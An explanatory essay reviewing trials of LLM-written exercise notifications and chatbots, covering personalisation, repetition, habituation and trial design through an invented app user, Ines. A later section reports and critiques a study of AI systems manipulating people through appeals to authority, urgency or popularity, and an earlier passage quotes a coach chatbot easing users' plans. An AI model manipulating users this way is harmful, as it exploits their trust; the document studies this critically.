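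PEARL is evidence for using a bandit to choose among approved, mostly human-written messages, but it doesn't estimate the effect of an LLM writing a new message to Ines every day. Its nudges did not mention the reader's own step counts or trends, which Lee and colleagues suggest adding in later versions.

### Bloom: adding an LLM to an exercise app

Jörke and colleagues did test LLM-written notifications, but alongside other LLM features and with far fewer people. In May and June 2025, they gave 54 people who owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch one of two versions of Bloom for four weeks. The 26 people in the LLM group could talk to a chatbot called Beebo, which also wrote their notifications and progress summaries and helped them plan each week. The 28 people in the control group planned their weeks from menus and received template notifications on the same schedule. Both versions showed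 a garden on the lock screen that grew as people completed their plans.

Both groups became much more active. Participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, and the share who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 36% to 72%. But the LLM version had no visible advantage. Daily steps rose by an estimated 692 less in the LLM group than in the control group (standard error 432). This difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1,540 steps fewer to 155 more. The LLM group's activity seemed to hold up better from week to week, but that difference was not significant either. Jörke and colleagues designed the study mainly to learn how people experienced the app, and say that detecting a small difference would have taken hundreds of participants.

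The 1,680-step increase can't be credited to either version, because everybody in the study had the app. Participants had volunteered, sat through an hour of onboarding and filled in weekly surveys, and the researchers paid them between $126 and $250. The baseline period also began in late winter. In PEARL, the control group's step counts rose by hundreds with much weaker encouragement.

The groups differed more clearly in what people thought and how they used the app. On a five-point scale, the belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points in the LLM group and 0.8 in the control group. Satisfaction with their activity rose by 1.4 points in the LLM group and 1.0 in the control group. Enjoyment of exercise hardly differed on the main survey (0.3 against 0.2), although people in the LLM group talked about it more in interviews. Several of them said they had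 become more forgiving of missed days or had started to count gardening and housework as exercise. Jörke and colleagues collected many survey measures and ran no significance tests on them, to avoid false positives, so a later trial would need to check these differences.

The LLM group spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the control group. Its members averaged about seven minutes on the first day and about two and a half on the last, while the control group went from two minutes to 12 seconds. The extra time came with no measurable gain in activity, though an app company might take it for success.

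Jörke and colleagues suggest that beliefs may change before behaviour does, as some theories of behaviour change predict. The slower decline in the LLM group fits this idea, but four weeks were too short to test it. One participant complained that Beebo "was talking me out of doing the work" by offering to make the plan easier, which fits a less welcome explanation. If many users had the same experience, a kind and flexible coach could leave people happier with their activity without making them do more.

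In the interviews, people in the control group described notifications as reminders, while those in the LLM group described them as coming from Beebo, even though they knew it was software. One said, "He's asking me, how did my strength and exercise go?" Another made a short exchange with Beebo part of every morning, and a third credited her extra movement to "my little Beebo". One person recovering from a car accident compared Beebo's encouragement to a physical therapist's.

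Jörke and colleagues warn that such cues could lead to emotional attachment or over-reliance and could weaken people's own motivation, but they did not measure these effects. Some of the participants' comments suggest otherwise. Participants in both groups mostly credited their plans, the garden and the notifications with keeping them on track, and few named the chatbot as the most useful feature. To find out whether anyone had come to rely on Beebo, the researchers would have had to remove it and track participants' activity afterwards.

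### Liking a message and acting on it

LLM-written messages do best in ratings. Hofer and colleagues and Song and colleagues both analysed a five-way field study in which 54 people rated 941 messages from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random templates | 2.62 |
| Templates chosen by a bandit | 2.76 |
| LLM alone | 3.79 |
| LLM with message history | 3.89 |
| Bandit and LLM | 3.79 |

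The gap of about one point between templates and LLM messages is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The three LLM designs did not differ reliably from one another, so using a bandit to choose the technique had no clear effect on ratings.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. The templates were shorter, and Song and colleagues note that length alone can make a message seem more personal. The templates also ignored what the participant had just written. Someone who had spent several minutes describing a hard day might get a request to enter the number of minutes walked. "I gave this whole message for like nothing," one participant told Hofer and colleagues. The advantage of LLM messages might be smaller in Ines's app, because she doesn't have to write anything before a message arrives and so a template would not disappoint her in this way.

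Gain-framed messages had an average rating of 3.74, compared with 3.22 for self-monitoring, 3.13 for social comparison and 2.93 for loss-framed messages. Gain framing's lead is partly due to the LLM, which favoured gain framing when it had the choice and whose messages people rated higher whatever the technique. When Song and colleagues' model allows for this, the gap between gain and loss framing falls from 0.8 points to about 0.5, so people still preferred to read about benefits. Neither paper reports steps, so it is unknown whether people walked more afterwards.

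The study included a standard questionnaire on motivation to exercise, before and after, but only 28 people completed both. They reported less guilt about not exercising (a drop of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 4) but agreed slightly more that exercise is a waste of time (a rise of 0.46). Neither change remained statistically significant after Song and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. The second survey fell in the final exam period, which may partly explain the more negative view of exercise. Since every participant received a mixture of all five methods, the questionnaire could not have shown which method caused any change in motivation.

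Mantena, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, built MHC-Coach by training an existing LLM further on 3,268 messages by human experts. Each message was written for one of five stages of readiness to exercise, from not considering it to having kept it up for some time. The researchers then showed 632 users of a heart-health app pairs of messages, one by MHC-Coach and one by an expert, and asked which they preferred. For general messages, 85% favoured MHC-Coach, and for messages matched to the user's own stage, 68% did. Two behavioural scientists who did not know who had written each message rated MHC-Coach's messages 4.4 out of 5 for likely effectiveness, against 2.8 for the experts' messages.

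People made these choices between two texts once, in a survey, when they were ready to read them. Mantena and colleagues had emailed 62,616 app users, so the 632 participants were about 1% of those invited, and half of the participants were already keeping up regular exercise. The scores from the two behavioural scientists are predictions about behaviour.

The messages users like best may not be the ones they act on. Ines might give five stars to "You've had a long week, so enjoy a quiet evening" and stay on the sofa, yet give two stars to "You said you'd walk at six" and go out. Several of the trials show this gap between ratings and behaviour. Bloom's LLM users rated the advice more highly and spent far longer in the app, but did not visibly move more. In PEARL, users gave a thumbs-up to between 79% and 90% of the nudges they rated, depending on the theme, yet these ratings were not among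 the inputs that helped most in predicting steps. Approval can also be only loosely tied to experience. In PEARL's exit survey, 49% of the control group members who answered said they would recommend the nudges, which they had never received.

Approval can still matter, because users who dislike messages may switch them off. Silacci and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Sun and colleagues in which 66 adults used a humorous chatbot, a plain one or none. Steps rose with the humorous chatbot compared with both alternatives, while the plain one did no better than none. Users' engagement appeared to explain part of the difference. The study was small and tested a chatbot, so its results may not carry over to notifications, but they suggest that how a message feels can sometimes affect what people do. A team cannot tell from ratings alone whether this happens in its own app.

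### Longer trials of automated coaches

The longest trials test whole coaching systems, so they are less informative about the messages. The best known concerns the Diabetes Prevention Program, a 12-month lifestyle course for people with prediabetes, whose raised blood sugar puts them at risk of type 2 diabetes. Mathioudakis and colleagues randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes and excess weight to a fully automated version or to one with human coaches. The protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, describes the automated version as a phone app and a Bluetooth scale. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* reports that the app gave personalised recommendations, lessons and self-monitoring tools, and sent push notifications that adapted to the user.

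The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that 31.7% of the automated group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had succeeded after a year. Participants succeeded by losing enough weight, by losing slightly less while also being physically active, or by lowering a blood measure of long-term sugar levels. The result was statistically compatible with the app being up to 8.2 percentage points worse, a small enough difference for the researchers to conclude that it was not inferior. A second review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, reports that more people started and completed the automated programme and that their median physical activity was higher, though their clinical results were no better.

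This trial is stronger evidence than any rating because it ran for a year and measured changes in people's bodies. But everyone was referred to a programme, so the trial cannot show how either group would have done without one. It also did not measure the effect of the notifications separately from the lessons, tracking and scale that came with them. It compared automated coaching with human coaching, so it did not test the effect of having an LLM write the messages.

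Silacci and colleagues' own six-month trial gives a less favourable result for AI. They assigned 280 young adults in Switzerland to exercise with human partners, to exercise with simulated partners run by an LLM, or to a control group. People with human partners walked more than those with simulated ones, but overall the partners did not raise activity above the control group's level. Here too, people valued the AI without walking more. They reported a stronger working relationship with the simulated partners, which were always available and non-judgemental. However, the dropout rate was 54%, and a simulated exercise partner is very different from a line of text on a lock screen.

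### Randomising days instead of people

PEARL and Bloom compared groups of people. A micro-randomised trial also compares different days for the same person. Suppose the walking app stops messaging Ines every day and instead has a 50% chance of sending her a message at noon each day. After 60 days, she will have had about 30 days with a message and 30 without. Her job, fitness and dog are the same on both kinds of day, and rain and bad moods fall on either kind by chance. If she walks more on days with a message, the cause is either the messages or luck, and with enough users luck averages out.

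Suppose that in days 1 to 20, users as a whole walk 260 more steps on message days than on silent days. The difference falls to 120 steps in days 21 to 40 and 40 steps in days 41 to 60. The average difference over the whole trial is 140 steps.

That average is correct, but most decisions need a different number. A company deciding whether to keep messaging people after day 60 should look at the 40. A company that had stopped its trial on day 20 would have reported 260 and expected it to last. HeartSteps, which did not use an LLM, showed this kind of pattern in real life. Its prompts raised step counts at first, but the gains then faded, as Song and colleagues recount.

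Detecting small effects also takes many users. If a person's steps typically vary by about 3,000 from day to day, a trial with 200 users has a margin of error of roughly 190 steps in each 20-day period. The first result, 260, would stand out, but 120 and 40 could not be distinguished from zero. Detecting a difference of 40 would take about 10,000 users. A team with a few hundred can learn whether its messages work at the beginning, but it can easily mistake a fading effect for no effect, or the reverse.

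The period over which the app counts steps also matters. If a message at noon moves Ines's usual evening walk to lunchtime, the app will record a large gain in steps over the next 30 minutes but none over the next 24 hours. A short window makes an effect easier to detect because it leaves out variation from the rest of the day, but the team also needs to check the full day's count.

PEARL's random group and the five-way field study were also micro-randomised, but the daily draw only changed which message people got or when, and everyone who was due a message still got one. Such designs can show that one sort of message works better than another, but not that a message works better than no message. For the walking app, the most useful daily draw would have three outcomes: no message, a message from an approved library, or a message newly written by the LLM. The difference in steps between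 the last two would be the LLM's own contribution.

### No-message groups and withdrawal periods

On a silent day in the middle of a series, Ines may still be acting on yesterday's message, or she may have started a habit that no longer needs one, so her steps that day don't show how much she would walk without the app. To estimate that, the team also needs a group of users who never get messages but whose steps it still records. The table adds such a group to the invented trial, in two versions. All figures are average steps a day.

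| Days | Message days | Silent days | No-message group, version A | No-message group, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 5,560 | 5,300 | 5,250 | 5,300 |
| 21–40 | 5,520 | 5,400 | 5,250 | 5,400 |
| 41–60 | 5,490 | 5,450 | 5,250 | 5,450 |

In both versions, the difference in steps between message days and silent days falls from 260 to 40. In version A, this is closer to success than failure, because the difference shrinks as people in the messaging group walk more on silent days. They come to average about 5,470 steps a day across message and silent days, while people who never get messages stay at 5,250. In version B, everyone walks more, perhaps because spring has come, and people in the messaging group walk no more on silent days than people who never get messages. Since they get a message on only half of days, the app is adding about 20 steps a day by the end.

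A third possibility is that the no-message group walked more than the messaging group did on silent days. In that case, users might be saving their walks for the days when the app prompts them, and the daily comparison would exaggerate the benefit.

DIAMANTE, a trial of text messages for people with diabetes and depression that did not use an LLM, had a control group that stayed in touch with the study but was not encouraged to walk. *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention* (Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. For six months, an algorithm chose two texts a day about activity for one group, the software picked two at random for another, and the control group received only a weekly question about mood. Without this contact, people who know they are getting nothing may lose interest. In PEARL, the control group had the highest rate of formal withdrawal, at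 13.5%.

The team also needs a way to measure people who stop using the app, since they are likely to be the ones it helped least. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that does this for 198 inactive office workers in Australia. Both groups receive a research-grade motion sensor by post at the start, after three months and after six, and wear it for a week each time. Someone who deletes the app in the second month can still provide a week of data at three months. The trial does not test LLM-written nudges, because its nudges come from a prepared library and the LLM only answers users' questions. Only the app group gets a Fitbit, so the trial compares the app and Fitbit together with no intervention.

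A withdrawal period shows how much of the effect lasts after the messages stop. In the walking app, the team could randomly choose half of the messaging group on day 60, stop their messages, and compare all three groups for another month. Suppose that in version A, people who still get messages stay at 5,470 steps and those who never got any stay at 5,250. If the people whose messages stopped average 5,450, they have kept nearly all of the gain and no longer need the app. If they fall to 5,260, the messages worked only while they kept coming. If they fall to 5,150, they walk less than people who never got messages, perhaps because they had got used to being told when to walk. The random choice matters because people who turn messages off themselves may already be losing interest in walking.

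None of PEARL, Bloom and the five-way study measured activity after the messages stopped. For Bloom, a follow-up period without messages would have directly tested the worry about over-reliance. A fall in steps would not by itself prove harm, since many people are glad to rely on an alarm clock or a pill reminder. But the result would help Ines judge whether she is paying for help in building a habit or for a reminder that she will need to keep.

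## Separating the effects of personalisation and repetition

On day 1, the walking app has only the information Ines entered at sign-up. By day 60, it also has two months of her steps, moods and notes, and she has received 59 earlier messages. Personalisation and repetition have increased together. If she responds differently in the second month, we can't tell from her record alone whether that is because the messages fit her better or because she has received more of them.

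A team can separate the effects of personalisation and repetition by varying them independently. Suppose it randomly assigns users to four groups, one for each combination of message type (generic or personalised) and frequency (weekly or daily). The table gives invented results for days 41 to 60, in extra steps per day compared with people who get no messages.

| | One message a week | One message a day |
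|---|---|---|
| Generic messages | 30 | 60 |
| Personalised messages | 50 | 180 |

If a company moved from weekly generic messages to daily personalised ones, its users would take 150 more steps, and the company might credit personalisation with all of them. But personalising a weekly message adds only 20 steps, and sending generic messages daily adds only 30. The other 100 come from doing both, and they are the evidence that personalisation becomes more effective over a series of messages. This combined effect is also the hardest to measure because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting it takes about four times as many users as detecting an average effect of the same size.

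A Kenyan trial from 2011, which did not use an LLM, came fairly close to this design. *Empowering Patients Using Smart Mobile Health Platforms* (2021) reports that researchers texted people reminders to take their HIV treatment and varied both the frequency and the wording. Short weekly reminders improved adherence, but daily ones did not, possibly because people got used to them or found them intrusive. Longer texts with encouragement worked no better than short ones. However, encouragement is very different from a message fitted to one person's data. Research on LLMs has mostly varied personalisation but not the number of messages.

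### Personality traits in single messages and whole sessions

Hofer and colleagues tried to separate the effects of personalisation and repetition statistically in their study of personality data. For each of the five moments that a participant described, eight versions of the message generator decided whether to send a message and what to write. Four versions received the participant's Big Five scores and four did not. The 90 participants then rated the messages in random order for qualities such as how appropriate or generic they seemed. They rated 2,345 messages in all, about 26 each.

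The statistical model splits the effect of personality information into two parts:

scoreᵢⱼ = controls + B·x̄ᵢ + W·(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + uᵢ + vᵢ·(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if the generator had person *i*'s traits when it wrote message *j*, and 0 otherwise, and x̄ᵢ is the share of that person's messages written with those traits. The term uᵢ allows for people who rate everything high or low, and vᵢ lets the effect of a trait-informed message vary from person to person. The model converts the score, an underlying quantity, into the probability of each rating from 1 to 7.

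Suppose Ines had rated 26 messages, 13 of them written using her traits. The within-person effect, W, measures whether she rated those 13 higher than the other 13. The between-person effect, B, compares her ratings with those of people who had a larger or smaller share of trait-informed messages.

W, the within-person estimate, was close to zero for all 17 outcomes. For how appropriate the content was, it was −0.001 (97% interval −0.07 to 0.07). Giving the LLM someone's personality scores did not make an individual message seem better to that person. But B, the between-person estimate, was 4.90 (2.17 to 7.79) for the same question, and it was clearly different from zero for 14 of the 17 outcomes. People with a higher share of trait-informed messages found the content more appropriate and the messages more personal, professional and effective.

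The figure of 4.90 looks enormous because it describes a jump from no trait-informed messages to nothing else. Nobody in the study was near either extreme. Shares ran from 40% to 57%, so the largest difference in the data is 0.17, and

0.17 × 4.90 ≈ 0.83

on the underlying score. If the model uses the common logistic scale, that slightly more than doubles the odds of a rating at or above any given point, such as 6. Hofer and colleagues' own predictions put the gain at about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale for most of the positive ratings. For someone with 26 messages, the whole range amounts to about 10 trait-informed messages against 15. It would be surprising if five extra messages, which people rated no higher than the rest, had raised their opinion of everything by 0.4 points.

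The results for negative emotions are a further reason for doubt. The largest coefficient in the study, −16.22, implies that people who received a larger share of trait-informed messages felt much less scared. But over 70% of participants gave negative emotions the lowest possible rating, and for some of these emotions the raw averages were higher among people with the largest shares, contrary to the model. Hofer and colleagues advise caution about these results.

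The study also did not randomise the share of each person's messages that used trait data. If every version had always sent a message, each person would have had 20 messages with traits and 20 without. The shares differ only because the LLM withheld some messages, and the odds of sending were 1.42 times as high for versions without trait data. All eight versions might send a message at a moment that obviously suited a walk, giving a share of 50%, but at a doubtful moment the versions with trait data would more often send nothing, which lowers the share. People who described more suitable moments could therefore have both a higher share and better ratings, even if the traits made no difference. Hofer and colleagues adjusted for health, activity and personality, and found that the share was only weakly related to anything they recorded (correlations below 0.15). That makes this explanation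 less likely, but the 20 questions may not have covered every reason a moment was unsuitable.

Even with random shares, the study could not have shown an effect building up over time. Participants rated all their messages in one session, and x̄ᵢ covers the whole session, so the model links Ines's rating of her first message partly to messages she had not yet seen. If exposure worked gradually, early ratings would be similar for everyone, and people with higher shares would pull ahead later. The analysis does not account for the order of the messages, so it cannot distinguish this pattern from a difference that existed at the start. The messages were also hypothetical, so participants had not received them while at work or tired, and had no chance to get sick of them.

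Hofer and colleagues interpret the pattern through communication accommodation theory, which holds that people build rapport with someone who repeatedly adapts to their way of speaking. They chose the theory after seeing the results, and say that only a longer study with random exposure could confirm it. Differences between people accounted for 54% to 81% of the variation in most ratings, which they take as a sign that exposure shapes perceptions. But shares varied so little that, on a rough calculation, they would explain less than 2% of the differences between people in how appropriate they found the content. Most of the rest probably arises because some people give higher ratings than others.

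W is the more reliable number for a team deciding whether to give the LLM Ines's neuroticism score, because it compares messages rated by the same person. Its value gives the team no reason to collect the score. More elaborate methods, such as training the model further on rated examples, also did not reliably beat a simple prompt.

### Five days of advice from a chatbot

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did randomise personalisation and followed people over several days, though with a chatbot instead of notifications. The 992 participants talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. In the control group, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. In the memory group, it received a summary of the earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire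 that participants had completed beforehand.

The table shows effects as *d*, a difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Akbulut and colleagues divide the difference by the variation that remains after their model accounts for stable differences between people, which tends to make *d* larger than the usual version.

| Outcome | Average rise per session | Effect of personalisation |
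|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.19 | None detected |
| How competent it seemed | 0.15 | None detected |
| How useful it seemed | 0.12 | None detected |
| Depth of disclosure, as people reported it | 0.12 | None detected |
| Pieces of personal information in the chats | 0.13 | Extra rise of 0.08 per session with memory |
| Willingness to take its advice | 0.08 | Lower at first: −0.35 with memory, −0.41 with survey |

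Closeness increased by about 0.76 in total from the first session to the fifth, while the average difference between any two groups was at most 0.08. Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot, although they had noticed it. Both personalised groups rated the chatbot as far more tailored to them than the control group did (0.67 and 0.79).

Personalisation did affect how people responded to advice. On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice, though by the fifth the survey group had made up roughly half of the gap. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a machine that seems to know them before they have got used to it. But the memory group was almost as reluctant as the survey group on the first day, when its chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on. The researchers also note that both personalised chatbots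 had instructions on how to personalise, which may have changed the tone of their advice.

Disclosure matters more for an app like Ines's, which asks her to write about her day. The memory group shared an average of 3.34 pieces of personal information, compared with 3.04 in the control group (*d* = 0.25), but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. The memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the control group did. If the effect is real, an app that remembers what Ines wrote could lead her to reveal more about herself without noticing, which would give the app more information to use in personalising its messages.

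The study also measured how comfortable people were asking others for advice. After five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts than before. The survey group did not show the same decline for friends and experts, and was more comfortable asking experts than the control group was (0.29). Both personalised groups also agreed less than the control group that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable (−0.23 with memory, −0.16 with survey). These results don't support a simple claim that personalisation makes people depend on AI.

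At the end, Akbulut and colleagues tested over-reliance by asking participants to list unusual uses for a paperclip. Participants believed they would earn 10 cents for each workable idea, up to 20 ideas, plus $2 if all 20 worked. An AI window offered 20 ready-made suggestions, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. On average, the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, and the survey group 0.17 more (*d* = 0.05 and 0.07), but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The memory group accepted 0.48 more workable suggestions than the control group (*d* = 0.17), but this analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests.

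The result is mildly reassuring but narrow. The suggestions were the same for everyone and had nothing to do with users' lives, so we can't infer much from them about whether Ines would follow bad advice about her knee. The scoring was also imperfect, since one of the uses classed as "impossible" was as a compass needle, and a magnetised paperclip can work as one.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of the changes to repeated exposure. That is a reasonable reading, but all three groups had five sessions, so repetition was not randomised. The changes could also reflect the different topics each day, people getting better at using the chatbot, or the exclusion of those who quit from the analysis. A fourth group that had only one conversation, on the fifth day, would have helped rule out these explanations.

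*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) describes one study with four weeks of daily conversations and another with a single conversation and a follow-up a month later. In the four-week study, 999 people had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations and 997 had one that started afresh each time. Akbulut and colleagues report that personalisation made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and to think that AI in general is conscious, but did not change how appealing they found the chatbot or how they fared emotionally.

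### What tailoring adds to a single message

Researchers have found both large and negligible benefits from tailoring a single message or conversation. Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages to match people's psychological profiles. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, people found the matched messages more persuasive than unmatched ones and were willing to pay or donate more. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that this advantage held across four studies.

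The contrary evidence comes from political persuasion. In a 2025 study that Akbulut and colleagues also summarise, Kobi Hackenburg and others tailored a chatbot's arguments to people's demographic details or starting opinions. This had only a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. *LLM-Generated Ads* describes a similar result from Argyle and colleagues. Their AI-generated content changed attitudes, but personalised messages did little more than a well-written generic one.

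Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the tailored messages were compared with. Tailoring can improve a bland message more than a strong one. It can also add less in a conversation, because any competent chatbot responds to what the person has just said, whether or not it has their profile. A notification can't do that, so the studies of single messages are closer to Ines's case. But as the ratings of exercise messages showed, asking people how persuasive a message is can't replace measuring what they do.

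Reviews have not settled the matter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between LLMs and human persuaders, only one of which involved personalised messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion by an LLM that adapts to hidden body-sensor data, describes the earlier evidence as mixed.

Personalisation can backfire when it is wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals addressed to the reader's own demographic group, a different group, or no particular group. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, while wrongly personalised appeals consistently did worse than generic ones. Over a long series of messages, the risk of a mismatch grows if the app relies on old data. A message about Ines's long meetings would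 be worse than a generic one if she had lost her job the week before.

### How quickly one-off effects fade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the effect of one conversation lasts. People in Britain discussed a policy with an AI system or with a human persuader, such as a champion debater or a professional canvasser. After 5 to 10 months, 2,782 of them rated their agreement again.

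| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The figures are shifts on a 100-point scale compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. The AI's effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Effects on behaviour also faded in a separate experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new donation decision and detected neither effect.

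The starting figures are a poor guide to the effects of notifications. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, whereas a lock-screen message has room for one claim at most. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters they had coached.

Effects can last for at least a couple of weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), changes in moral judgement were still present after 14 to 16 days among the 47 people who returned. Neither study followed people closely enough to show how much of an effect survives until the next day, which is what matters for a daily app. Suppose each message adds 100 steps on the day it arrives, and a fraction *r* of any gain carries over to the next day. With a message every day, the total settles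 at

100 / (1 − r)

extra steps. If a fifth of the gain carries over, that is 125 steps, so nearly all of the effect comes from today's message. If four-fifths carries over, it is 500. A series can therefore have a much larger effect than any single message, even if users never come to like or trust the app more. The formula assumes that the 60th message works as well as the first.

### Habituation

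That assumption often fails. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions: Experimental Design Considerations* (2020) warns that people who get frequent notifications pay less attention to them and may eventually stop noticing them. Users can get used to several things at once, including the phone's buzz, the time of day, the kind of appeal and the wording. An LLM can easily vary the wording, but in the five-way field study, adding past messages to the prompt to prevent repetition did not reliably improve ratings.

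He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, studied habituation to personalised videos over 28 days. Their 31 participants did wall-sits and crunches to exhaustion at home every day. Before each exercise, 16 participants watched a short AI-edited video showing their own face on a fitter person's body. Researchers call this self-modelling, because the example people follow is a better version of themselves. The other 15 participants got only instructions.

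Both groups improved, but in the last week the video group's gains since the first day exceeded the control group's by 31 percentage points for wall-sit time and 28 points for crunches. Most of this lead came in the first two weeks. The video group's progress then slowed, and by the fourth week the two groups were improving at about the same pace. Interest in the exercises also jumped in the video group, peaked around days 5 to 7 and then fell. One participant blamed the "high repetitiveness of the videos"; each person had only two for each exercise.

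The videos seem to have stopped widening the gap between the groups, but the gap did not close, so whether the nudge wore off depends on which of these one measures. He and colleagues suggest that people got used to the videos and meanwhile adopted the fitter self as their own standard. This is plausible, but so are other explanations. Physical gains slow as people approach their limits, even if their motivation holds up. The slowdown was statistically significant in parts of the month but not over the full 28 days. Because nobody in the video group stopped watching, the study could not show whether people still needed the videos in week four.

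Only 15 of the 31 participants were still active at the end. In the control group, those who stayed had enjoyed exercise more from the start than those who left, so the video group was compared with controls who were unusually keen on exercise.

The study cannot isolate personalisation, because the control group saw no video. A video of the same exercise with a stranger's face might have worked just as well. An earlier one-week experiment by the same researchers gives some reason to suspect this. Messages in a clone of the participant's own voice, which were also personal, showed no reliable benefit, and many listeners found the voice funny or distracting.

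*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) estimates how an activity suggestion on one day of a six-week study affects activity in the final week. The suggestions did not come from an LLM. Suggestions later in the study had diminishing returns. Some participants may have formed a habit and no longer needed prompts, or they may have tired of the messages and stopped reading them. A company can stop messaging people who have formed a habit, but people who are tired of the messages need different ones, or fewer.

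### Does repeated manipulation wear off more slowly?

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people recovered 28% more slowly after three or more manipulative exchanges with an AI system. Habituation might be expected to have the opposite effect, making manipulation less effective with repetition. In the experiment, 120 people each completed 12 tasks with an AI system whose replies appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or altruism, or were neutral. The researchers recorded whether people followed the AI's suggestion, how confident they were and how much they trusted AI, and checked whether the effects persisted after a day and after a week.

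That would matter a great deal for a daily app, but the evidence for it is weak. Asif and colleagues did not observe recovery directly. They derived the recovery rate from a model borrowed from epidemiology, in which people are susceptible (S), influenced (I) or recovered (R). Two of its equations are

dI/dt = βSI − (α + ν)I

dR/dt = αI − μR

where β governs how fast people become influenced, α is the rate at which awareness leads them to recover, μ is the rate at which recovered people become susceptible again, and ν represents repeated exposure. As printed, a larger ν makes people leave the influenced group faster, whereas the claim is that repetition keeps them in it longer. People who leave through ν also don't arrive in any other group, so the population in the model shrinks. The equations would need correcting before they could represent the finding.

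The paper also does not make clear who the comparison group was. The statistics for the main test imply that all 120 people experienced all five kinds of reply. Everyone therefore had at least four manipulative exchanges by the end, which leaves no group with fewer than three. The 28% figure may come from comparing earlier and later points in the session, but the paper does not say so and gives no margin of error. Its full table breaks down recovery rates by type of appeal, not by number of exchanges. The table also gives a recovery rate for the neutral replies, although these contained no manipulation.

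Asif and colleagues report other numbers that conflict. They give the share of variation explained by the type of reply, their main effect, as 0.41, but their test statistic implies about 0.19. They report the correlation between the intensity of manipulation and people's vulnerability as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

Repeated manipulation could still have lasting effects, and an experiment could test this without a model of recovery. Researchers could randomly give people zero, three or six manipulative replies among neutral ones, then count how often they accept a poor suggestion a day and a week later. The researchers would have to use harmless topics and explain the deception afterwards.

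### Five mechanisms and how to tell them apart

Repetition can change the effect of Ines's messages through at least five mechanisms, which can operate at the same time.

| Mechanism | What changes over the series | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | She feels more at ease with the app, whatever it sends | Ratings rise as fast for generic messages as for personalised ones |
| Trust | She comes to believe that its advice is good | She follows new kinds of advice more readily, and less readily after a visible mistake |
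| Habit | She walks without needing a prompt | Steps rise on silent days and stay up when messages stop |
| Habituation | She pays less attention to the messages | Her response recovers after a break or a change of format |
| Resistance | She starts to resent the pressure | She mutes or dismisses messages, above all the insistent ones |

Habit and habituation are hard to tell apart in step counts because both reduce the difference between days with a message and days without one. PEARL's advantage shrank in the second month, which could be due to either or to neither. A study can separate the two by including some days without messages and a period when messages stop altogether.

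Resistance and habituation both lower the response to a message, but they need different remedies. A new style may win back a user who has stopped noticing the messages, but a user who feels nagged may take it as more nagging, and would respond better to fewer messages or to choosing when they arrive. A team could test this among users whose response has dropped, by randomly offering some a new style and others control over the schedule.

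Distinguishing trust from familiarity matters most when judging manipulation. If Ines trusts the app because 40 accurate messages have helped her, she will be more likely to believe an invented claim on day 41. The rise in perceived competence in Akbulut and colleagues' study could reflect this kind of trust or simply familiarity with the chatbot. A change in trust also does not always change behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy in conversations about giving to charity, but did not consistently change donations.

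A team can learn how much its users trust the app from unintentional mistakes, such as wrong weather forecasts, but it should not send false messages to find out. If the app tells Ines that it will stay dry and she gets soaked, her trust should drop. The team can then compare her responses to messages over the next few days with those of similar users whose forecasts were right, to see how much her response depends on the app being reliable. If it depends only on familiarity, one wrong forecast should make little difference.

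Researchers can also look at whether trust rises before people become easier to persuade or only afterwards. Data like those in *Talk2AI* (2026) can show this order. The dataset contains persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults in four waves, with measures of persuasion after each session. However, these are conversations people took part in, not messages that an app sent unprompted.

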